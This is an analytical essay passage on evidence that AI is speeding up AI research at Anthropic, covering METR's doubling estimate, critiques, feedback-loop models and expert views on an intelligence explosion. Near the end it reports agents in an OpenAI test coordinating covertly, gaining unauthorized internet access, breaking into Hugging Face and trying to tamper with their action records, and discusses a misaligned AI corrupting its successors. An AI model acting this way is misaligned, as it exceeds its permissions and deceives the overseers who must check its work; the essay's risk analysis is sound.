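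In informal polls on the company's Slack in October, users of the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The drop from 12 to 1.9 is the largest so far between one measure and the next, though the 12 may be greatly exaggerated.

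### Doubts about the doubling

Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a skeptic who thought the report was "missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and found the report alarming, also wanted much more and better evidence.

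Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would help competitors and give others a way to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

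Critics also question METR's independence because its access depends on Anthropic's cooperation. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models. METR also contradicted Anthropic, finding that the company's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration then under way.

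Toby Ord made the most specific objection to the 1.9 figure. Claude Mythos, one of the models behind the steeper trend, came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord estimated from the same scores that progress was about 1.4 times as fast as before.

Anthropic's earlier figures show why the jump matters. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 (the document on testing and safety published with the model) put the earlier trend at about 13.6 index points a year. It put Claude Mythos Preview 5.8 points above that trend and Opus 4.7, a later release, only 1 point above it. Growth at 1.9 times the old rate would add about 26 points in a year. Subtracting a single jump of 5.8 points leaves about 20, or roughly 1.5 times the old rate. Ord may not have calculated it this way, but a jump of that size is enough to account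 for much of the difference.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had allowed it to publish. METR did say that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Shlegeris's reply is fair to anyone who thinks METR relied on one graph, but readers have to accept evidence they can't see.

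METR listed several reasons it might have overestimated the acceleration, including that Anthropic's progress during the comparison period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when compared with other companies' models instead of its own past, so it may partly have been catching up. However, Rodriguez reports that an economist, Karthik Tadepalli, tested METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and ended up convinced.

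All of these figures apply to tasks that are easy to grade, and an acceleration in such narrow capabilities might not extend to broader, less tidy work. An index can also miss real progress. METR pointed out that growth in AI's mathematics scores had not sped up much while AI was helping to settle famous open problems. METR gives this as one reason it might have underestimated the acceleration, along with evidence that some growth rates had recently risen further, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's text.

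### Anthropic's own threshold

The difference between 1.5 and 2 matters in practice for Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. By then the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development.

The published estimates rose toward that threshold during the autumn:

| Estimate | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
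|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report | less than 2 times |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 times |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | about 1.7 times |
| METR, from benchmark scores | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, overall judgment | about 2 times (1.3 to 3) |
| Ord, from the benchmark scores | about 1.4 times |

Part of this rise comes from adding newer models. METR's figure was higher than the one in the Haiku card because METR included models that Anthropic had not released. It had scores for three of these, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. The August risk report covered events only up to July 15. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview and 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Anyone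 looking only at public models would therefore have missed some of the acceleration.

The figure behind the August statement was also close to the threshold of 2. Rodriguez reports that METR got 1.97 when it analyzed Anthropic's private numbers, but the difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to measure.

Anthropic soon changed its position. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) traces the change through the documents the company filed before going public. In an earlier version of its prospectus, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it said that it had done so, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic said that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though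 this assessment is uncertain".

Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the card covers one model and the filing covers the direction of the company's research. Even so, a forecast is an odd basis for saying that a threshold has been met, and neither statement included the evidence outsiders would need to judge whether it has. On November 5 McCandlish had promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's analysis of its progress, including where it stood relative to its safety policy.

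### Whether the loop sustains itself

If METR is right and AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, but better models add nothing more, progress would stay about twice as fast and there would be no explosion. Rodriguez describes a speed-up that keeps growing, so that two years of progress would fit into six months, then three months, then six weeks. This would require a loop that can sustain its own acceleration.

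Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close AI research is to an acceleration that sustains itself. They applied their elasticity condition to an index of AI capability and calculated that each additional point would have to raise research productivity by 15 percent. They estimated the actual increase at 9 percent. Over ten points, that would make research 2.4 times as productive, but the threshold is 4 times. On these figures, the feedback loop helps a great deal but can't sustain an acceleration without growing inputs from outside.

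As in Burtsev's model, a company can speed up while its loop is below the threshold. Suppose one more index point makes further progress 15 percent harder, and AI makes research 9 percent more productive. If the company adds no other resources, the pace of progress falls by about 5 percent. If it also puts 10 percent more people and computing power into research, the pace instead rises by about 4 percent.

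This is why METR's finding about training compute doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, but it was still growing, and nobody has observed what would happen at Anthropic if that growth stopped.

The technology writer Ramez Naam was more skeptical than Cunningham and colleagues. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he argued that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The 15 and 9 percent figures imply that about 1.7 times stronger would be enough.

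Much of this difference could arise because the estimates start at different points in the loop. Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much better AI raises research productivity. Naam gave more weight to results, and he read OpenAI's scores on real research tasks as flat. Gains can shrink between the researcher and the result, as when the researcher with the 40-hour week gained 22 percent but her company gained only 5 percent. If a 1.7-fold gap in productivity were combined with a fourfold loss between productivity and actual progress, the whole loop would be about 7 times too weak, which is within Naam's range.

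Both estimates came before METR's November report, which allows a rough check:

1. At 1.9 times the old rate of 13.6 points a year, Anthropic's models gained about 26 index points in a year.
2. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra speed, progress without it would have been 1.18 times the old rate.
3. Suppose that half of the old rate came from larger training runs and that they kept contributing the same amount, 0.5. Research then contributed 1.4 with AI and would have contributed 0.68 without it.
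4. AI therefore made research about 2.1 times as fast.

The gain per index point depends on when that help arrived. AI was already helping somewhat before October 2025, but suppose for simplicity that the whole effect came during the following year:

| Points over which AI's effect on research grew | Increase in research speed per point |
|---|---|
| All 26 points | 2.8% |
| The last 10 points | 7.5% |
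| The last 5 points | 15.5% |

The first row is about a fifth of the 15 percent that the loop needs, in line with the optimistic end of Naam's range. The second is close to the 9 percent that Cunningham and colleagues estimated, and the third is just over their threshold. METR thinks AI's contribution grew during the year, which suggests that the first row is too low for the newest models. But the published evidence doesn't show whether the second or third row is more accurate. More detailed estimates of the acceleration might, but KSL reports that Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish about them.

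The calculation also assumes that a point means about the same on both indexes, and the share of progress that comes from larger training runs is a guess. If all progress came from research, AI would have made research only 1.6 times as fast, and every figure in the table would be lower. Ord's reading of the scores would also lower the figures. METR's finding therefore makes a very weak loop less likely, but it doesn't show that the loop has crossed the threshold.

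Some researchers drew a stronger conclusion. Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, said the report made him think superintelligence within one to two years was much more likely. He had good reason to change his estimate of the present speed-up, but predicting superintelligence that soon also requires the speed-up to keep growing. The main published support for continued growth is that METR looked for limits in algorithms, computing power for training and experiments, and data, and saw no evidence that any of them would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But METR's view of these limits changed several times during the investigation, and it wasn't confident in its final view.

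On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. In the same post, he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. He also said that AI could not yet build its successors without people, but might be able to in the near future.

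If a full round of improvement takes six months, a 14-day wait makes it about 8 percent longer, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would make it a third to a half longer. Rounds may have become shorter, since Anthropic finished training three internal models in about four months. If a round takes six weeks, a 14-day wait would make it a third longer. Each new model would be just as useful to researchers after the wait, so a loop strong enough to sustain itself would still accelerate, but people would have more time to examine each model before it helped build the next.

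## The dispute over what narrow cases prove

METR studied a single company, and outsiders can't see much of its evidence, so people still argue from older, simpler cases about whether an intelligence explosion is coming. Compilers are a popular example because nobody disputes how they behave, but people cite them to support opposite expectations.

### Decades of self-improvement without an explosion

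Skeptics point out that compilers have been compiling their own source code since 1958. They argue that programs have improved themselves for more than 60 years without causing an intelligence explosion, so an AI that improves itself probably won't cause one either.

This record does refute the claim that any program able to improve itself will do so ever faster, since one counterexample is enough. Anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion has to explain what the AI has that a compiler lacks.

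The record of self-compiling compilers is much weaker evidence about AI, because people who expect an intelligence explosion also expect compilers to stop improving. Yudkowsky predicted both. A result that both sides expected can't favor either, and looking at more compilers doesn't change that, because they all stop for the same reason.

EURISKO is a fairer test because it could change its own rules. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that self-improving programs of this kind can explode and that they never do. If he thought EURISKO had a 95 percent chance of stalling even if such programs can explode, its failure should raise his confidence that they never do from 50 to only about 51 percent. If he had put that chance of stalling at 50 percent, the failure should raise his confidence to 67 percent. How much EURISKO's failure proves therefore depends on how good a candidate it was,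 and it was a crude program that relied heavily on Lenat.

The halting problem rules out a perfect compiler, but it doesn't limit how fast an imperfect program can improve, and an AI researcher only has to find some improvements. One of Yudkowsky's readers, who wanted a proof instead of a track record, was therefore wrong to write that the halting problem made an intelligence explosion within 48 hours "completely bogus".

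### Whether compilers are too limited to matter

Ordinary compilers stall because they can't redesign their own method. The usual reply to the skeptics is that compilers are therefore no evidence at all about a system that can. That conclusion goes too far, because a system that can redesign its method may still stall if the returns are poor. Yudkowsky's imaginary searching compiler could choose better optimizations on every pass, but it still stopped at a 25 percent gain because k was only 0.2.

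The reply can also be used to explain away any failure. Yudkowsky wrote that EURISKO lacked "insight", but if the only sign of insight is that a program keeps improving, then every program that stalls must have lacked it. Tim Tyler, a reader who had also written about self-improvement, made a similar complaint when he asked whether Yudkowsky thought a machine either had insight or lacked it.

### Tyler's small steps

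Tyler thought that machines were coming to understand code gradually. He had worked on refactoring tools, which reorganize source code without changing what the program does. For example, when a programmer renames a function, the tool changes the name everywhere the function appears. These tools had improved over decades in "thousands, or even millions of tiny steps", and Tyler saw no sign of a sudden jump.

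Another commenter answered that the machines weren't writing the code for any of those steps. If they were, and if they wrote it faster than people, their self-improvement would look different from the process Tyler described.

Both could be right, because Tyler was talking about the size of the steps and his critic about who takes them. Many small steps would be enough for an explosion if machines took them quickly and each one sped up the next. Tyler's experience is therefore evidence against a single great insight, but not against rapid growth. The critic showed only that the pace could change, since a machine that writes its own improvements may still run out of good ones.

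Machines have since begun to write some of the steps. The PostTrainBench benchmark tests how well an AI agent can improve another model by training it further. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 468* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9 percent in September 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23.2 percent by March 2026. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 34.1 percent by itself and 44.7 percent inside Locus, a research agent from the company Intology. Intology says that with more computing power, the models Locus trained collectively beat a version of the small model Qwen3-1.7B that human developers had tuned.

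This partly meets the critic's condition. But the agents were improving models far smaller than the ones they run on, so their work didn't make the agents themselves any better. The agents' scores also rose mainly because Anthropic had built better Claude models, and people did much of that building.

### Editors, mice and chips

Tyler also made the gradualist's argument. Compilers help people write better compilers, editors help people write better editors, and faster computers help with both. He called this an ongoing "technology explosion" and traced it to photosynthesis and sexual reproduction, billions of years ago. On this view, AI that improves AI continues an old process that has produced steady progress.

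Exponential growth isn't always dramatic. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy gives the example of a savings account that pays 1 percent interest, which grows exponentially but never makes its owner suddenly rich. The money takes about 70 years to double. At 100 percent interest, it would double every year, still growing exponentially. So even if AI is one more compounding process, it could be a very fast one.

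Yudkowsky thought the old loops were weak because so little of the gain went back into making further gains. He doubted that computer science would be far behind without Engelbart's mouse, but thought the outcome might have been very different if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. When Hanson doubted that modern computers made office workers only 10 percent more productive, Yudkowsky replied that what mattered was how much better people had become at making tools, not at office work.

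A former Intel engineer disputed Yudkowsky's guess that better computers would hardly speed up Intel's work on chips. The engineer, who had spent two years on the manufacturing side, said that progress depended heavily on computing power, probably in a close to linear way. Engineers also couldn't easily replace one fast processor with many slow ones, because software that divides its work among many processors is hard to write and even harder to change. The engineer guessed that with computers from ten years in the future, a design cycle might run hundreds of times as fast. Yudkowsky admitted that he'd had no idea how much chipmakers relied on physics simulations.

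The engineer added two details that support the gradualist. Manufacturing limits how many transistors fit on a chip, and improving it requires physical experiments, many of which faster computers wouldn't speed up. Design cycles had also stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex. Intel therefore had a strong feedback loop, but designing the next chip used up the extra computing power that the last one had provided. Intel's experience is much better evidence than the compiler that real feedback can produce steady progress. It also shows that predicting an explosion requires knowing how quickly the work gets harder as well as how strong the feedback is.

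The comparison with AI is weaker if people stop being essential to the work. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) accept in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that chips already help to design better chips. But they think a loop in AI software could differ because AI would take over a growing share of the tasks, so each advance would speed up more of the work. The history that gradualists cite covers only the period when people did the designing, so it can't show what would happen if AI took over that work.

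### Hanson's case for shared progress

Hanson saw no reason to treat changes to the design of minds as a special case. He argued that many important innovations let people deliberately change something they couldn't usefully change before, which creates new possibilities for growth everywhere else. Yet lasting changes in the growth rate have been very rare. He also expected AI to advance through many separate contributions from groups that trade with and copy one another, so no single project would leave the rest of the world behind.

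Yudkowsky gives the best reply, which is that human brains hardly changed during that history, so past growth rates may be a poor guide if AI changes the minds doing the inventing. Hanson's few exceptions also show that growth rates can change, and he thought another large increase was possible.

Later progress has supported much of his picture. Modern AI depends on enormous investment, chips from a worldwide industry, and text written by millions of people, rather than on one team's secret insight. Several companies have stayed close to the frontier, and Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models lag the best closed ones by about four months. But only a few companies can afford to compete at the frontier. If METR is right that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, a large change can also happen inside one company before it has much visible effect on the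 wider economy.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*, similarly expect intelligence to grow through many minds that interact with one another and with people. They call the picture of a single huge mind raising itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption". The growth they expect could still be very fast and controlled by a few people or companies. For example, a million AI systems doing research and criticizing one another's work would form a society of minds, and one company could own all of them.

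### Chollet's case about the environment

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion was impossible. Crivello quotes his summary in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. Chollet argues that a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He says most human intelligence is in civilization rather than in individual brains, and that their environment currently limits people. A brilliant person with no language, books or tools would invent very little. By the same reasoning, an AI with a better "brain" would soon run into the limits of its surroundings. According to Mind Matters (2018), Chollet expected AI and civilization to keep raising human intelligence, but at a linear pace.

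He also denied that general intelligence exists, citing a theorem that no problem-solving method beats the others across all possible problems. A forum reply, *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that the theorem matters only where all data is equally likely, which isn't true of the physical universe. An AI would only have to outperform people in this universe. The reply answers his use of the theorem but not his argument about the environment.

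Yudkowsky addressed the larger argument in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). Chollet had criticized people who treat intelligence as a superpower that gives its holders almost supernatural control over their environment. Yudkowsky replied that this was a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view. The comparison is strong because human ancestors started with no civilization and built one, which suggests that a better brain can change the environment that limits it.

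Yudkowsky's other comparison works less well. He wrote that the civilization of 2017 could be said to have "magic" from the perspective of 1517. But brains barely changed in those 500 years, so nearly all of the difference between the two civilizations came from accumulated knowledge and tools, as Chollet would have expected.

Language models complicate Chollet's case. They learn mostly from what civilization has written down, which fits his claim about where intelligence resides. But a model can absorb that material in months, and a company can then run as many copies as its chips allow. Chan and colleagues report that in 2023 the best systems could do AI research tasks that take an expert seconds, and that they have since progressed to tasks that take hours or days. Whether that progress is faster than linear depends on the scale used to measure it, but it is hard to reconcile with the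 idea of a system stuck at the limits of its environment.

Chollet's argument remains strongest where AI has to wait for physical processes. Chan and colleagues expect AI to be able to test changes to its own software quickly, while advances in biology may depend on slower and more expensive experiments. An AI researcher's environment is mostly a data center, which is much easier to speed up than a hospital or a laboratory working with living cells, though the number of chips still limits its speed.

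Ord notes that by 2019 Chollet was defining intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new abilities. On that definition, a model that needed much of the world's writing to learn its skills could be highly capable, and could speed up AI research, without being very intelligent.

### Why speed matters for safety

Ord gives four reasons why recursive self-improvement could be extremely dangerous:

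- AI capabilities might advance faster than safety research, careful decisions inside the company, and society's ability to respond.
- A single misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend, could deliberately corrupt every AI that came after it.
- Each new model might be such a large jump that society lost the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones.
- The gap between the leading AI and a rival a few months behind would widen, which could let the winner take everything.

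Most of these dangers don't require an explosion. The table gives the amount of progress, measured in time at today's pace, that would occur during three fixed periods:

| Speed of AI progress | Two years spent passing a law | Six months between model releases | Three-month lead over a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 2 years | 6 months | 3 months |
| 2 times | 4 years | 1 year | 6 months |
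| 5 times | 10 years | 2.5 years | 15 months |
| 10 times | 20 years | 5 years | 2.5 years |

If progress ran at five times today's pace, a law that took two years to pass would arrive after what would now be ten years' worth of progress. How much this harms safety depends on whether protective work speeds up too. Chan and colleagues think attack and defense might keep pace with each other in computer security, where AI can do much of both. Keeping pace is harder in biology, because AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient.

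More frequent releases could keep the jumps between models small, but they wouldn't give people more time. If progress were six times as fast and a company released a model every month instead of every six months, each jump would be the same size as before, but people would have one month instead of six to find the problems with each model.

An AI could corrupt its successors even if AI progress did not speed up. The danger depends on how much of the building the AI does and how well people check its work. Thompson's compiler could put a security flaw into every later version without becoming any better at compiling. An AI that wrote the training code for its successor could do something similar, though faster progress would leave less time to catch it.

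Chan and colleagues also worry about AI systems that act outside the limits people set. In July 2026 OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents security tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorized internet access, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. These agents weren't designing a successor, but if similar systems did, people would have to trust them.

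The gap between rivals depends most on whether self-improvement keeps accelerating progress. With a constant fivefold speed-up, a three-month lead would grow to 15 months' worth of progress at the earlier pace and then stay there. If progress kept accelerating, the lead would keep growing unless the rival copied the leader's methods.

Expecting gradual progress is therefore no reason to assume that AI will be safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to take off relatively gradually. In September he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats loss of control as one of many challenges that would follow if AI fitted decades of scientific and technological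 progress into years or months.

### What 25 researchers thought

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics. The others worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

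Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement. But 16 interviews included technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five.

Since 20 of the 25 people were in one group and 16 were in the other, at least 11 must have been in both. These people expressed doubts about explosive growth but still considered automated AI research one of the worst risks. They may have thought an explosion was unlikely but too dangerous to ignore, or that a smaller speed-up was dangerous enough.

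The interviewers described an intelligence explosion as exponential growth in capabilities that eventually needs no people. Steady exponential growth fits this description, so a researcher could accept an "explosion" in this sense without expecting the growth rate to keep rising.

News reports overstated the experts' agreement. According to Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026), all but two experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. Field and colleagues wrote that all but two were comfortable discussing, or at least speculating about, an explosion as if it followed naturally from automation.

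Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. A former company researcher said that people at the companies had watched earlier objections "turn out to be false". A professor described skepticism as part of academic culture. Both groups had reasons to be biased, since companies need to impress investors and some academics feared that colleagues would think them cranks if they talked about an intelligence explosion. One company researcher took the gradualist's side and objected to treating self-improvement as something that "one day somebody will try" and get working.

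The study can't show how common these opinions are. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. They also recruited some people for having published on it. The interviews ended just before the period in which METR found faster progress at Anthropic, so some participants may have changed their minds since.

Compilers also came up in the interviews when Field and colleagues asked about a proposed international rule that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. One participant said a difficulty was that "any kind of AI includes some intelligence and a compiler optimization". A rule that covered every kind of self-improvement would apply to ordinary programming tools, so it would have to specify which improvements need approval. The participants disagreed about such "red lines", but almost all favored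 more transparency from AI companies.

### The warning of September 2026

Chan and colleagues, a group of 22, are more prominent. They include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They also include Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, who wrote earlier arguments for a software intelligence explosion, so the paper isn't an independent check on that work.

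They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that fits years of progress into months or less, and conclude that preliminary evidence suggests one is possible. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reported them as saying that AI able to automate its own improvement "will create" one. This is stronger than what they wrote, although Olson added that they consider an explosion far from certain.

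They estimate that a single company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or small pieces of text, per day. In a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly one working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. The estimate assumes that AI can match an expert at today's running costs, and it leaves out the computing power needed for the researchers' experiments.

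Their estimate of the possible acceleration uses the same kind of equation as Jones's model of research:

1. They average results by Ho and Whitfill for three areas of AI research. This gives a λ of 1.40 for the effect of additional research labor and a β of 1.01 for how quickly ideas get harder to find.
2. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. The next doubling then takes about 76 percent as long.
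3. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast, and a year's worth at today's pace takes about five weeks.

This calculation starts from full automation and assumes that neither computing power nor data limits progress. The inputs are also very uncertain. Progress speeds up only if λ/β is above 1, and for two of the three research areas the 90 percent range extends below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38. Chan and colleagues also warn that the data behind these inputs come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, which may have made research labor look more productive than it would be with a fixed number of chips.

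The average λ of 1.40 is surprising because it implies that twice as many researchers make about 2.6 times as much progress, whereas Jones's model allows at most twice as much. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, progress would not accelerate. If λ were 1 and the ratio of λ to β stayed the same, β would be about 0.72 and the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. The forecast depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured well.

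Some forecasters are more confident. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

Chan and colleagues argue that governments should prepare for an explosion now, because it would move faster than normal policymaking, though they don't give a date for one. They suggest developing ways to limit how quickly companies scale up automated research, and requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does and how fast their models are improving. Better estimates of the returns would also require figures on how companies divide their spending among human researchers, experiments and running AI researchers. Most of that information is currently available only inside the companies.
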